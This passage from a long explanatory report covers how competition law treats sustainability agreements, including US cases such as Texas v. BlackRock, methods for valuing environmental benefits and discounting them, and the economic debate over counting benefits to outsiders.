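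Suppose that American Express's rules cost shops $10 million and give cardholders rewards worth $12 million. If shops and cardholders are in one market, the plaintiffs have not shown any harm and American Express does not have to justify its rules. If they are in separate markets, the shops have lost $10 million and the court must decide whether the cardholders' $12 million may count. In the MasterCard case, the EU's Court of Justice treated the two sides of a very similar system as separate markets and required an appreciable gain for the shops themselves.

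The US ruling has limited application to other agreements because it covers only platforms that connect two customers in a single transaction, and the restraint was in American Express's contracts with shops, not in an agreement among competing card companies. The ruling also doesn't extend to people outside the platform. The trial judge had found that shops passed the fees on in higher prices to all their customers, including those who paid cash and got no rewards, but the majority did not treat the cash customers as part of the market.

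A lawsuit by college athletes gave the Court a more direct opportunity to decide the question. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) capped what its member universities could give their athletes, which harmed the athletes in the market for their work. The NCAA justified the limits by arguing that fans valued amateur competition, a benefit to buyers in another market. In 2019 the trial judge struck down the limits on education-related benefits such as computers and postgraduate scholarships. She left other pay limits in place because she thought unlimited pay might reduce demand from fans.

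When *Alston* reached the Supreme Court in 2021, some outside parties argued that judges should not sacrifice competition for workers to improve a product for consumers. The Court noted the argument but did not rule on it, because the athletes had not made it. It upheld the trial judge's order and did not review the limits she left in place, because the athletes had not appealed them.

The same problem came up in *Epic v. Apple*. Apple's rules restricted competition in app distribution and payment processing, but some of the benefits arose in the market for phones. The Ninth Circuit observed that the Supreme Court had opposed counting such benefits in the Philadelphia and Topco cases but had considered them in others. It decided the appeal without resolving whether they should count.

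Unlike the law on public safety, the law on benefits in other markets is therefore unsettled. Trial judges sometimes count a gain to buyers in those markets if nobody objects. Even a clear ruling in favour of counting such gains would cover only people who buy something, such as sports fans or phone users, and not people who merely breathe cleaner air. It would also require a gain in competition or product quality.

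### Smog, carmakers and coal

US antitrust enforcers have sometimes challenged agreements that allegedly slowed efforts to reduce air pollution. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest US carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The companies had agreed to share patents and publicise their progress only jointly. According to the government, they also agreed to hold back exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models, although they could have fitted them a year earlier. The defendants settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to restrain each other's work on pollution controls.

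Like the European Commission in the 2021 diesel case, the US government argued that carmakers had suppressed competition in making cleaner cars. Its theory did not depend on how many people the smog had made ill. Smog victims also sued, but in 1973 the Ninth Circuit ruled that farmers whose crops the smog had damaged could not recover triple damages, because the carmakers had not restrained competition in any market where the farmers did business. In 1976 the court also rejected a demand that the carmakers fit pollution controls to older cars, which would have cleaned the air without restoring competition.

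Fifty years later, the Justice Department investigated carmakers for agreeing to pollute less. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with California's air regulator to raise the average fuel economy of their new cars each year, to about 50 miles per gallon by 2026. The federal government was planning to freeze its own standards well below that. In August the department asked the four companies whether they had broken antitrust law by agreeing with one another. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. John Elias, a lawyer in the antitrust division, later told Congress that the division's leaders had ordered the investigation the day after President Trump attacked the companies on Twitter.

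No court heard the case, so it did not settle whether four separate promises to a regulator amount to an agreement among competitors. In a similar later case, the largest manufacturers of heavy trucks agreed with California in 2023 to follow its emissions rules, and the FTC investigated whether this unlawfully limited the supply of diesel trucks. It closed the investigation in August 2025 after the companies promised not to enforce the deal or make another like it.

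In the largest current case, eleven states led by Texas sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024. The three own large stakes in competing US coal producers. The states alleged that the managers had used their shareholdings together to make the producers cut output, and that this raised prices. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton called the firms a "cartel". As evidence of an agreement, the states pointed to groups the managers had joined, such as Climate Action 100+, whose members publicly promised to use their shares to reduce emissions.

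In May 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement in the case, which Paxton welcomed as support for the states. The managers' lawyers told the judge in June that the firms had done nothing to influence the coal companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, Vanguard Fight High-Stakes Texas Collusion Case* (2025). On 1 August Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the claims continue. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he did not decide whether the firms had an agreement or whether it raised prices.

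According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, he found enough circumstantial evidence to suggest an agreement, including the managers' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change". A motive that might have helped the managers under a European climate exception therefore counted as evidence that they had conspired. The states had argued from the start that concern about climate change does not excuse an illegal deal, which is consistent with what the Supreme Court told the engineers and the defence lawyers.

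Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $29.5 million and, for five years, not to urge any company held by its US funds to reduce carbon emissions. It also agreed to leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, an international network of investors, and to stay out of organisations that require members to commit to climate goals. The settlement sets no precedent, but other asset managers can see what Vanguard agreed to.

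BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. In March 2026 they asked the judge to dismiss the claims based on what people paid for electricity, arguing that electricity buyers were too far removed from coal. In May they added that the chain of effects "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties" (Perera, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*). As of September 2026, the Climate Litigation Database listed no ruling on that request, and no court had decided whether the alleged agreement was unlawful.

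Michigan's attorney general tried the opposite approach in January 2026, with a lawsuit resembling the smog case that accused BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil, Shell and the American Petroleum Institute of conspiring to hold back renewable energy. The Justice Department argued that the lawsuit was unlikely to succeed (PYMNTS, *DOJ Says Michigan’s Antitrust Lawsuit Against Major Oil Companies Faces Legal Hurdles*, 2026). In September the court dismissed the federal claims for lack of antitrust standing, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). Standing requires a sufficiently direct link between the illegal conduct and the plaintiff's own loss. The judge was not convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused people to pay too much for energy (Drugmand, *Court Nixes Michigan’s Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil*, 2026).

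The department's contrasting positions fit the administration's support for fossil fuels, but the two lawsuits also differ legally. Texas says that specific coal producers cut their output and that prices rose between 2019 and 2022. Michigan had the much harder task of showing what energy would have cost if companies had not held back products that hardly existed. Both cases were argued over what energy buyers paid, without considering the people who would gain from less coal or those who lose from more oil.

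### How close has any court come?

No US court appears to have upheld a restraint among competitors because it benefited people who buy nothing from the firms or who are not yet born, though a few decisions have come close.

The nearest precedent for counting benefits to non-consumers is *Appalachian Coals v. United States* (1933), decided during the Great Depression. The Supreme Court allowed 137 coal producers to sell their coal through a single agency, and wrote sympathetically about unemployment and "communities dependent upon profitable production". Those communities included non-consumers such as miners' families and local shopkeepers. But the Court allowed the agency because the producers faced too much competition from other coalfields to control the price, and it treated the benefit to the communities as background. In 1940 the Court condemned oil companies for a scheme to prop up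 petrol prices and read the 1933 decision very narrowly. Lawyers now rarely rely on *Appalachian Coals*.

In 1996 a federal judge in Michigan let two nonprofit hospitals in Grand Rapids merge, partly because they had promised to limit their prices and keep caring for people who could not pay. Those people were patients, however, and the case involved a merger. In the college sports cases, judges upheld limits that competitors had agreed on, at the athletes' expense, for the sake of fans who buy tickets and watch broadcasts.

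Courts also count future benefits, for example when two firms cooperate on a drug that patients will be able to buy in ten years. Even patients born after the firms signed the agreement count, because they will be buyers. A court would look for evidence that the drug will be better or cheaper. A person in 2100 who will never deal with the firms has no comparable claim.

Competitors who want to protect such people have had more success with legislatures than with judges. Congress gave the universities their exemption for financial aid within a year of their settlement with the government. Firms may also lobby together for a law that binds all of them, even one that reduces competition. The Supreme Court confirmed in the defence lawyers' case that such lobbying is lawful, but held that the lawyers had broken the law by stopping work until the city gave in.

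## How are benefits to outsiders and future people valued?

To weigh a benefit such as cleaner air or a cooler climate against the euros that buyers lose through higher prices, an authority has to express the benefit in euros too, even though it has no market price. Economists can estimate what people would pay for the benefit, or they can estimate the damage that the agreement avoids and put a price on that. Inderst, Sartzetakis and Xepapadeas (2021) explained both methods in *Technical Report on Sustainability and Competition*, written for the Dutch and Greek competition authorities, which had asked how to measure benefits to society and to future generations.

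The choice of valuation method affects how fully benefits to outsiders are counted. Surveys of buyers capture other people's benefits only as far as the buyers care about them. An estimate of avoided damage includes everyone who would have been harmed, so the authority must then decide whose avoided harm to count.

### What would people pay?

Economists can sometimes infer willingness to pay from things people already buy. Suppose houses in a city sell for €500 less for every extra microgram of dust per cubic metre of air, after allowing for size, location and other differences. Cutting the dust from 30 to 27 micrograms is then worth €1,500 to each household. This covers everyone who lives there, including people who buy nothing from the firms that cut the dust. But the method works only for benefits that people notice where they live, so it would miss a cut in carbon dioxide emissions from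 a distant power station.

Researchers have to run surveys to value such benefits. They may ask directly whether someone would pay €5 more for a greener product, then ask about €10 if she agrees or €1 if she refuses. Or they can infer the amount from a series of choices between products, as in the Dutch chicken study. An OECD note for competition authorities describes such choice experiments as the dominant method in environmental economics.

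People tend to overstate what they would pay when the payment is imaginary, as may have happened in the chicken survey, so Inderst and colleagues suggest telling respondents about this tendency beforehand. Respondents may also want to look generous, which is less of a problem if the survey is anonymous. Long lists of features tire respondents and make their answers more random. If the survey leaves out the option of changing nothing, respondents have to choose products they may not want, which distorts the estimate.

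Inderst and Thomas (2022) argue in *Reflective Willingness to Pay* that valuing benefits by what people actually buy also has problems. A shopper in a hurry may look only at the price, even if she would care about pollution after thinking about it. The price may also stand out more in some shops than in others. Suppose the average product costs €5 and scores 10 for quality, and a rival costs €4 and scores 9. The rival is 20% cheaper but only 10% worse, so shoppers notice the price. If the average price were €20 and the rival cost €19, the saving would still be €1, but the rival would be only 5% cheaper and still 10% worse, so shoppers would notice the lower quality.

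Inderst and Thomas conclude that a person has no single true willingness to pay. They want authorities to also consider what buyers would pay if they had good information and time to reflect. That is reasonable when shoppers know almost nothing about a product's effects, but different surveys may give an authority several figures for the same person. In *The Scope and Limitations of Incorporating Externalities in Competition Analysis* (2022), they suggest choosing the figure that gives the most weight to sustainability, because the law treats sustainability as an important goal. This is the weakest part of their proposal. They object to experts replacing buyers' preferences with ones the experts consider better, yet an authority that always picks the highest figure comes close to doing so. Survey answers are also hypothetical, while buyers will actually have to pay the higher price in the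 shop.

People's answers also depend on what others buy, as in the chicken survey. *Firm Competition and Cooperation with Norm-Based Preferences* (Inderst, Sartzetakis and Xepapadeas, 2023) shows that the same market can then settle on either a more or a less sustainable product.

### Paying for your own choice, or for everyone's

Inderst and Thomas also distinguish between what a buyer would pay to change her own purchase and what she would pay for everyone to change theirs. They use the example of a cleaner but more expensive car fuel. Suppose a region has a million identical drivers, and clean fuel costs each of them €60 more a year. Each driver who uses dirty fuel harms every person in the region by a hundredth of a cent a year. A selfish driver won't switch alone, because she would pay €60 to avoid a hundredth of a cent of harm to herself. If all the drivers switch, she still pays €60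 but avoids a million times as much harm, or €100. In symbols, she compares the harm *x* with the price difference *p* when she decides alone, and *N* × *x* with *p* when all *N* drivers change together.

So the same selfish person would refuse to buy the clean fuel but welcome an agreement that made everyone buy it. A survey about only her own purchase would miss nearly all of her benefit from the agreement.

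The authors nevertheless hesitate to let competition authorities use the second question. Someone who hardly drives could vote for a price rise that other people would pay. A government could compensate heavy drivers with a tax allowance, but a competition authority can't. People may also have strong views about purchases that do them no harm, such as their neighbours' books, and the authors doubt that such views should limit anyone's choices. This last objection is much stronger for moral disapproval than for pollution, since cleaner air benefits a person's lungs whatever she thinks of other people's driving.

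Because researchers cannot survey people who are not yet born, Inderst and Thomas (2022), in *Prospective Welfare Analysis*, propose forecasting what new buyers will want and how present buyers' tastes will change. They say future buyers matter mainly when an agreement is hard to reverse, because otherwise firms can change their products when tastes change. People who never buy the product still count only to the extent that buyers would pay to benefit them, much as under the Commission's rule on future benefits.

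### What is the avoided damage worth?

The other method starts with the harm. For air pollution, researchers estimate how much an agreement would reduce the dust that people breathe, use medical studies to work out how many illnesses and deaths that would prevent, and put a money value on those, using the value of a statistical life for the deaths. An authority seldom has to repeat these steps, because others have published prices per kilogram of pollutant. Inderst and colleagues reproduce a list by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft in which a kilogram of the finest dust does €79.50 of damage, with a range of €56.80 to €122.

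The choice of pollution prices can decide a case. ACM valued the cleaner air from closing the five Dutch coal plants at about €30 million a year, against a cost of €75 million. CE Delft's later price for ordinary fine dust is almost the same as ACM's, but its prices for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide are roughly four times as high. At CE Delft's central prices, the same emission cuts would be worth about €106 million a year, and the plan would have passed. Even at its lowest prices, they would be worth about €75 million, enough to break even.

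That does not prove ACM wrong. It used prevention costs for both gases because national caps applied to them. If the caps were binding, the waterbed effect would have left the air no cleaner overall. CE Delft's prices would have been right only if the closures reduced total emissions. Those prices are also averages for all Dutch sources, and gas from a tall chimney usually does less harm per kilogram than gas from a car exhaust.

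For carbon dioxide, the equivalent price is the social cost of carbon, the value today of all the damage that one more tonne will do. Economists use a model of the climate and the economy to estimate how much the extra tonne warms the planet in each future year and how much income people lose as a result. They convert each year's loss to its value today and add up the results. The total covers the whole world over a very long period.

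Estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide vary widely with the discount rate. Inderst and colleagues cite estimates by the economist William Nordhaus for a tonne emitted in 2020. In 2010 dollars, the damage is $140 at a discount rate of 2.5%, $87 at 3%, $41 at 4% and $23 at 5%. According to the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research group at New York University, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated $210 for a tonne emitted in 2024, at a rate of 2%.

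At the other extreme, Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, use a figure of only $7 per tonne of carbon, or about $2 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Their estimate is low mainly because they assume people become less vulnerable to the climate as they get richer. Tol (2025), in *Meta-emulation*, nevertheless found that published estimates are generally too low, because their assumptions about damage, discounting and risk differ from what specialists in those subjects have found.

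An authority can avoid this dispute by using the cost of meeting a climate target instead, as the UK authority does. Inderst and colleagues accept this if the target reflects what society wants. They consider the resulting price a useful benchmark, but warned in 2021 that it was usually much lower than the social cost of carbon. An EU emissions allowance then cost €20 to €30, while a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern had recommended a carbon price of $40–80 for 2020. But the cost of meeting a target rises as the target gets stricter. The UK government's value for 2030, £294 a tonne, is higher than most of the damage estimates above.

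In May 2025 Clark (2025), then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told US agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the government had stopped maintaining a uniform estimate of climate damage, and that they should consider only domestic effects unless the law required more. During President Trump's first term, counting only damage within the US and using higher discount rates had cut the official estimate from $43 a tonne to between $3 and $5, according to Agarwala and Tol. In January 2026 the EPA also stopped putting a money value on the health gains from less fine dust and ozone, as Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) reports. An American firm that wanted to value either kind of benefit could not simply use a current government figure.

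### How much less is a later benefit worth?

To compare a price rise today with damage avoided decades from now, economists discount the later amount. They usually derive the rate for society as a whole from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

- **r** is the discount rate, the yearly fall in the value of an extra euro.
- **δ** (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, which measures how much less a person's wellbeing counts for each year that it lies in the future. People who set it above zero point to impatience or to the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit.
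- **η** (eta) measures how quickly an extra euro loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a euro is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.
- **g** is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

The formula comes from asking how many euros today would do as much good as one euro in year *t*. The later euro does less good because its owner is richer, which gives the term ηg, and that good counts for less because it comes later, which gives δ.

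Inderst and colleagues compare the values that well-known climate economists have chosen. All of them expected growth of 1.3% a year. Stern set δ at 0.1% and η at 1, so his discount rate was 1.4%. Nordhaus used the same η but set δ at 3%, which gives 4.3%. After fifty years of such growth, people are almost twice as rich, so both economists would count an extra euro as doing them about half as much good. Stern's δ reduces the value only slightly further, so €100 due in fifty years is worth about €50 today. With Nordhaus's δ, the wellbeing of people living then counts for less than a quarter as much as ours, and the same €100 is worth about €12.

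The effect of the rate grows with the delay:

| Discount rate | €100 due in 5 years | €100 due in 50 years | €100 due in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €95.15 | €60.80 | €36.97 |
| 2% | €90.57 | €37.15 | €13.80 |
| 5% | €78.35 | €8.72 | €0.76 |

Raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% cuts the present value of savings that a buyer receives in five years by less than a fifth. It cuts the present value of a benefit to someone living a century from now by about 98%. The rate therefore matters most for future people, almost all of whose benefits lie far ahead. In September 2025 the EPA told users of one of its air pollution tools to apply rates of 3% and 7% instead of 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. At 7%, €100 due in fifty years is worth €3.39 today.

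Discounting also needs a different justification when the people who pay are not the people who benefit. A buyer who gives up money now and gets it back later could have earned interest on it, so it makes sense to discount at that rate. When the people are different, δ compares one person's wellbeing with another's. Many philosophers and some economists think that someone's date of birth is no reason to count her for less, which would bring δ close to zero. The other term, ηg, is easier to defend, because it counts a gain for less when it goes to someone richer, as we do among people alive today. But it justifies discounting only if future people are actually richer. If a disaster made consumption shrink by 1% a year, then with Stern's values r would be −0.9%, and €100 due in fifty years would be worth about €157 today.

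Nobody knows the right discount rate for the next century, and this uncertainty is a reason to use a lower one. Suppose that 1% and 5% are equally likely. The €100 due in fifty years is then worth the average of €60.80 and €8.72, or €34.76, which is equivalent to discounting at about 2.1%. Over a hundred years, the average is €18.87 and the equivalent rate is about 1.7%. The economist Martin Weitzman proved in 1998 that this rate keeps falling as the delay gets longer, because the high-rate case soon adds almost nothing to the average.

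The social cost of carbon already includes a discount for future damage, so an authority that multiplies tonnes by it must not discount the damage from each tonne again. By using this figure, the authority also accepts the view of the economists who calculated it about how much future people matter, perhaps without realising it.

### An invented climate agreement

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that all the producers of a household product agree to use a cleaner process. Ten million people buy the product, all in one country of 70 million, and each pays €20 more a year, which costs buyers €200 million a year in total. The cleaner process avoids 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which is worth €400 million to the world at €100 a tonne.

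As a first approximation, divide the benefit equally among the 8.2 billion people alive. Each gets about 5 cents.

| Whose benefits count | Benefit a year | Harm a year | Result | Carbon price needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 million buyers | €0.5 million | €200 million | Fails | about €41,000 a tonne |
| All 70 million residents | €3.4 million | €200 million | Fails | about €5,900 a tonne |
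| Everyone alive | €400 million | €200 million | Passes | €50 a tonne |

The world gains twice as much as the buyers lose, yet an authority that counts only buyers would need a carbon price of about €41,000 a tonne to approve the agreement. Counting all residents makes the benefit seven times larger, but it is still less than 2% of the harm. The benefit to all 450 million people in the EU would be only about €22 million. An authority that followed the UK valuation rule would instead credit the full €400 million to residents, without dividing it by population.

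Buyers would be fully compensated only if they cared about other people. Each buyer gets 5 cents' worth of a better climate for her €20, so she would need to value what the agreement does for everyone else at €19.95 a year. That is not absurd, since her switch avoids 0.4 tonnes, which is worth €40 to the world. But firms would have to show by a survey that buyers on average feel this way, with all the problems that arise when respondents aren't spending real money. Asking her what she would pay for everyone to switch helps much less here than it did with the fuel, because a selfish buyer still gains only 5 cents when all ten million buyers switch together.

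Local air pollution is different. Suppose the harm is again €200 million and the benefit €400 million, but the benefit comes from removing about 5,000 tonnes of the finest dust. The dust stays in a region of 16 million people, including all ten million buyers. If everyone breathes the same air, the buyers' share of the benefit is €250 million. This exceeds the harm, so the agreement passes whether the authority counts benefits to buyers, residents or everyone. Much of the gain also comes within a few years, so the discount rate hardly matters.

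### When is headcount the wrong way to divide?

Exposure to the dust also varies within the region. If the buyers live mostly in the suburbs and each breathes in half as much dust as the other residents, their share falls from €250 million to about €182 million, and the agreement fails if only buyers count. An authority therefore needs to know where the buyers live as well as how many there are.

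Equal shares are less accurate for climate change. Agarwala and Tol estimate each country's own social cost of carbon, which is the damage that falls within its borders. It is larger in countries with more people, but it also depends on their income. Richer people lose more money but a smaller fraction of their income. In Agarwala and Tol's main calculation, that fraction falls by about 0.36% for every 1% rise in income, so someone with four times the average income loses about 2.4 times as much money as an average person. If the 70 million people in the example were that rich, their share would be closer to €8 million than €3.4 million, which is still only about 4% of the harm.

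A euro lost also matters more to a poor person. Inderst and colleagues describe how to allow for this by multiplying each person's gain or loss by the average income divided by her own, raised to the power η. With η equal to 1, a person with four times the average income has a weight of a quarter, which reduces her loss from 2.4 times that of an average person to about 0.6 times. Agarwala and Tol note that such weights would make the global social cost of carbon much larger and shift it decidedly towards poorer countries. The weights also apply to the price rise. If the buyers in the example earned half the average income, their €200 million loss would count as €400 million, and the agreement would no longer clearly benefit the world.

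National shares also leave out connections between countries. Agarwala and Tol call it "a convenient but flawed assumption" that damage in one country has no effect on damage in another. A failed harvest abroad can raise food prices at home, so residents may lose more than the damage within their own borders.

The calculation also leaves out future people. It divides the €400 million among the 8.2 billion people alive today, although a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries. If half the value belongs to people not yet born, the buyers' share falls from about €0.5 million to about €0.25 million. A lower discount rate would give more weight to the distant future, which would raise both the total and the proportion that goes to people not yet born.

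## Should competition law count outsiders at all?

In the invented climate agreement, buyers lose €200 million a year while the world gains €400 million. Whether an authority should approve it depends on whether people who buy nothing from the firms should have a claim under a body of law that mostly protects buyers, and better measurement cannot settle that. Lawyers and economists disagree about what is fair and about what firms would do if the law let them cooperate more.

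### Do buyers deserve compensation?

In early 2021 Pierre Régibeau, then the European Commission's chief competition economist, asked whether authorities could allow agreements that meant "taxing the people who buy, to benefit those who do not buy". The competition lawyer Maurits Dolmans thought the question was backwards. In *Sustainability agreements and antitrust* (2021), he asked why producers and buyers should be free to impose costs on people who don't buy.

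The polluter pays principle, which the EU Treaty adopts for environmental policy, holds that polluters should bear the cost of the damage they cause. A price that leaves out an externality is too low, so people buy too much. A household whose washing machine does €60 of damage to other people has been benefiting at their expense. If an agreement raises the price, the household loses an advantage it had no right to, so it cannot demand compensation. On this view, consumers' fair share of the benefits can be much less than full compensation.

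Cleary Gottlieb's *Draft CMA Guidance on Environmental Sustainability Agreements* (2023) turned the principle into a test, under which buyers receive a fair share if:

price increase < buyer's own benefit + everyone else's benefit, divided by the number of buyers

The machine from the earlier examples fails the Commission's test by €15. It passes this test by €45, because the €60 worth of cleaner air for other people is included.

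The law firm also appealed to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that rules are fair if people would accept them without knowing their own place in society. Someone who might be either the buyer or the neighbour would probably want the polluter to pay. But she would not know whether she was rich or poor either, and Rawls cared most about the worst off. If poor households buy the cheap machines and better-off ones get most of the clean air, she might choose differently.

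Another difficulty is that firms that raise prices together keep any extra revenue left after paying for the cleaner process, whereas a government that taxes pollution can spend the revenue on the people who lose out. If the better machine costs only €30 more to make, the law firm's test would let manufacturers charge almost €100 more and keep almost €70 of it, although they are polluters too. To prevent this, an authority would have to rely on the rule that firms may restrict competition only as far as necessary, and it would need to know the firms' costs to apply that rule.

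However, the principle answers the authorities' worry that counting outsiders would let any good cause justify an agreement. It covers only harm that the product itself causes, so it could support an agreement among carmakers to cut exhaust fumes, but not one among supermarkets to fund a hospital by raising food prices. It also covers harm to people abroad. Cleary Gottlieb argued that if the UK ignores benefits to people abroad, foreign authorities have a reason to ignore benefits to people in the UK.

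Simon Holmes, a member of the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal, relies more on the EU treaties, which require all EU policies to take environmental protection into account. In *Climate change, sustainability and competition law* (2023), he treats those provisions as a basis for counting sustainability. Galli and Santoni (2026), in *Green Rules, Fragmented Fields*, agree that the treaties allow this, but think that the conditions for an exemption, and the evidence needed to meet them, leave limited room for it.

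Galli and Santoni cite a review of 4,048 EU decisions, opinions and speeches from 1960 to 2022. Of the decisions where sustainability was relevant, 83% of the Commission's but only 29% of the EU Court's endorsed it as a goal of competition law. Holmes's reading therefore has the least support in the EU Court, which has the final say.

### Would the first firm to go green lose its customers?

Both sides agree that low prices can reward the dirtiest producer. Galli and Santoni describe a resulting legal imbalance in which a firm may face a fine for agreeing with its rivals to phase out a dirty material, while a firm that keeps using the material and undercuts cleaner rivals generally does not.

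Dolmans's example is Shell, which a Dutch court ordered in 2021 to cut its emissions by 45% from their 2019 level by 2030. Shell objected that its competitors faced no such order. Dolmans suggested letting oil companies agree to meet the same standard, while admitting this might be wishful thinking. An appeal court lifted the order in 2024.

Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Leonard Treuren, economists then at the University of Amsterdam, are sceptical that such cases are common. In the online magazine ProMarket, they discussed compressed deodorant, which the consumer goods company Unilever often used as an example of the problem. The smaller can holds the same dose with less packaging, and Unilever shared its patents with rivals, but shoppers thought they were getting less. Schinkel and Treuren saw this as a failure to explain the product, and thought an agreement to save the planet should be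 more ambitious.

### Who would decide, and who would pay?

Schinkel and Treuren also object that an authority which counts outsiders becomes a "redistributor of wealth", a political role for which nobody elected it. They expect the money to flow from poor to rich, because people who already buy the expensive green product get cleaner air for nothing, while people who bought the cheap one have to pay more. The manufacturers' own figures in the washing-machine case fit this, with much larger expected price rises in the countries where people bought more of the low grades. But poor people often live near busy roads and factories, so an agreement that cleans the air there may help them more than it costs them. An authority would have to check this in each case.

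BEUC (2020), the European consumer organisation, wanted to keep the consumer welfare standard so that consumers would not pay a disproportionate price for the green transition. It thought the standard would not block agreements that really helped.

In slides for CEPR (2022), a network of economists, Schinkel added that an authority would need to know the preferences of all citizens, not just those of buyers. Published carbon prices solve much of this problem for the climate, though not for animals or working conditions. Parliaments can give authorities the mandate they lack. Austria's did so in 2021 by adding an exemption for environmental benefits to its Cartel Act, so its authority no longer has to decide whether those benefits count. But Austria cannot exempt agreements that Article 101 prohibits.

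In *Greening Antitrust is a No-Go* (2022), the legal scholar Edith Loozen objects on principle to counting outsiders, starting from the idea that a market consists of voluntary exchanges between individuals. In Loozen's view, competition law first protects the process by which people find better deals, and only then considers what a particular restraint might achieve. Firms must therefore compete on every feature of a product except those that public rules fix. A parliament can remove efficiency from competition by banning inefficient machines, but manufacturers who agree on such a ban make a public rule without the authority to do so. In *EU antitrust in support of the Green Deal* (2024), Loozen concluded that even the Commission's limited use of collective benefits goes beyond these principles.

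One objection is that pollution is not a voluntary exchange, because the neighbour who breathes the smoke never agreed to it. Loozen can answer that this is why a legislature should deal with pollution, so the dispute is about what should happen when the legislature doesn't.

Dolmans thinks that regulation is usually too slow and carbon taxes too unpopular. The price of EU emissions allowances had risen above €60 a tonne in 2021, but he considered this less than the damage a tonne causes, and the system covered only some greenhouse gases and a fraction of the world economy. Schinkel and Treuren fear that agreements would slow regulation further, because ministers could say that industry was already dealing with the problem and blame the competition authority if it objected.

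The Dutch coal case partly supports both sides. After the competition authority objected to the plan to close five coal plants, parliament did pass a law ending coal-fired electricity by 2030, but only six years later.

### Can cartels hide behind good causes?

Schinkel and Treuren expect that firms allowed to cooperate will offer the smallest benefit for the largest price rise they can get. They think both Dutch test cases fit this pattern. The electricity producers refused to give up the emission allowances their closed plants would no longer need, and the chicken plan covered only the 30% of birds bred for Dutch consumption.

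Counting outsiders can also weaken the authority's position in negotiations. Suppose an agreement costs buyers €50 million and they receive a quarter of any environmental benefit. The firms have to deliver benefits worth at least €200 million if only the buyers' share counts, but €50 million is enough if everybody's benefits count. Schinkel (2023) concluded that the more widely an authority counts benefits, the less environmental benefit the agreements deliver.

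This assumes that firms facing the stricter test would deliver the €200 million instead of dropping the plan. That is plausible when buyers get a quarter of the benefit. In the hypothetical climate agreement, buyers got about one part in 800, and no authority could negotiate an agreement that compensated them from so small a share.

Firms have colluded to hold back cleaner technology. Besides the German carmakers, the Commission fined truck manufacturers in 2016 and 2017 for fixing prices and agreeing when to introduce new emission technology. Marco Colino (2024) points out in *Antitrust's Environmental Footprint* that punishing such cartels can help the environment.

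Dolmans accepts the danger and proposes three checks. First, buyers' willingness to pay must be too low, and regulation too weak, to solve the problem. Second, the agreement must meet the usual legal conditions that it be necessary and leave competition in place. Third, each firm must benefit in the long run when its rivals become cleaner, in a way that matches the public interest. He would also give more credit to firms that publish their agreement and discuss it with outsiders. Publication would expose a crude price-fixing scheme, but not an agreement that did slightly less for the environment than competition would have.

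### What do the economic models show?

Economists have tried to work out when that would happen. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production*, modelled two firms that sell similar products. Each firm first chooses how sustainable to make its product, and then, having seen the other's choice, decides how much to produce. The price of the first firm's product is:

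p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂

- **a** is what buyers would pay for the first unit of an ordinary product.
- **v₁** is the product's sustainability, measured so that one more unit makes buyers willing to pay one more euro. It costs the firm rv₁²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last.
- **q₁** and **q₂** are the two firms' outputs.
- **γ** (gamma) measures how easily buyers switch between the products. It is close to 0 if they hardly compete and close to 1 if they are almost identical.

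Schinkel and Spiegel compared ordinary competition with three kinds of agreement among firms that care about sustainability only because buyers pay for it. The table shows what their formulas give for one example, γ = 0.5 and r = 2, with the result under competition set to 100.

| What the firms agree on | Sustainability | Consumer surplus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
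| Sustainability only | 70 | 88 | 103 |
| Output only | 123 | 76 | 100 |
| Both | 74 | 62 | 108 |

A competing firm makes its product greener partly to take customers from its rival. When the two firms decide together how green to be, they see that these gains cancel out, so both spend less on it. An agreement on output instead raises the profit on each customer, so the firms compete harder for customers by making their products greener. Sustainability therefore falls under the agreements that authorities are most willing to consider and rises under the output agreements they treat most harshly.

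Neither agreement raises sustainability if firms must provide full compensation. Firms that coordinate sustainability would have to return it to the competitive level, so the agreement would achieve nothing. Firms that coordinate output would have to produce as much as before, which removes one of their reasons to invest, and in the example sustainability falls to 94.

Output agreements could sometimes help buyers too. But in *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren (2022) found that when sustainability affects the cost of making each unit, firms lose money on every output agreement that helps buyers, so they would not propose one. They also cite a result that output agreements always harm buyers when there are more than two firms.

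Schinkel and Treuren concluded in *Corporate Social Responsibility by Joint Agreement* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) that only benefits to outsiders could justify an output agreement. They still preferred regulation, because a rule requiring the same level of sustainability would leave buyers and firms together better off.

Schinkel and Spiegel's results depend on several assumptions:

- **Each firm keeps most of the credit for going green.** One firm's effort may also improve the whole industry's reputation. Let s be the part of that effort which raises demand for the rival's product too. If s is greater than γ/2, agreeing on sustainability raises it above the competitive level. In the example that happens above 0.25, and above about 0.37 such an agreement does better than an output agreement.
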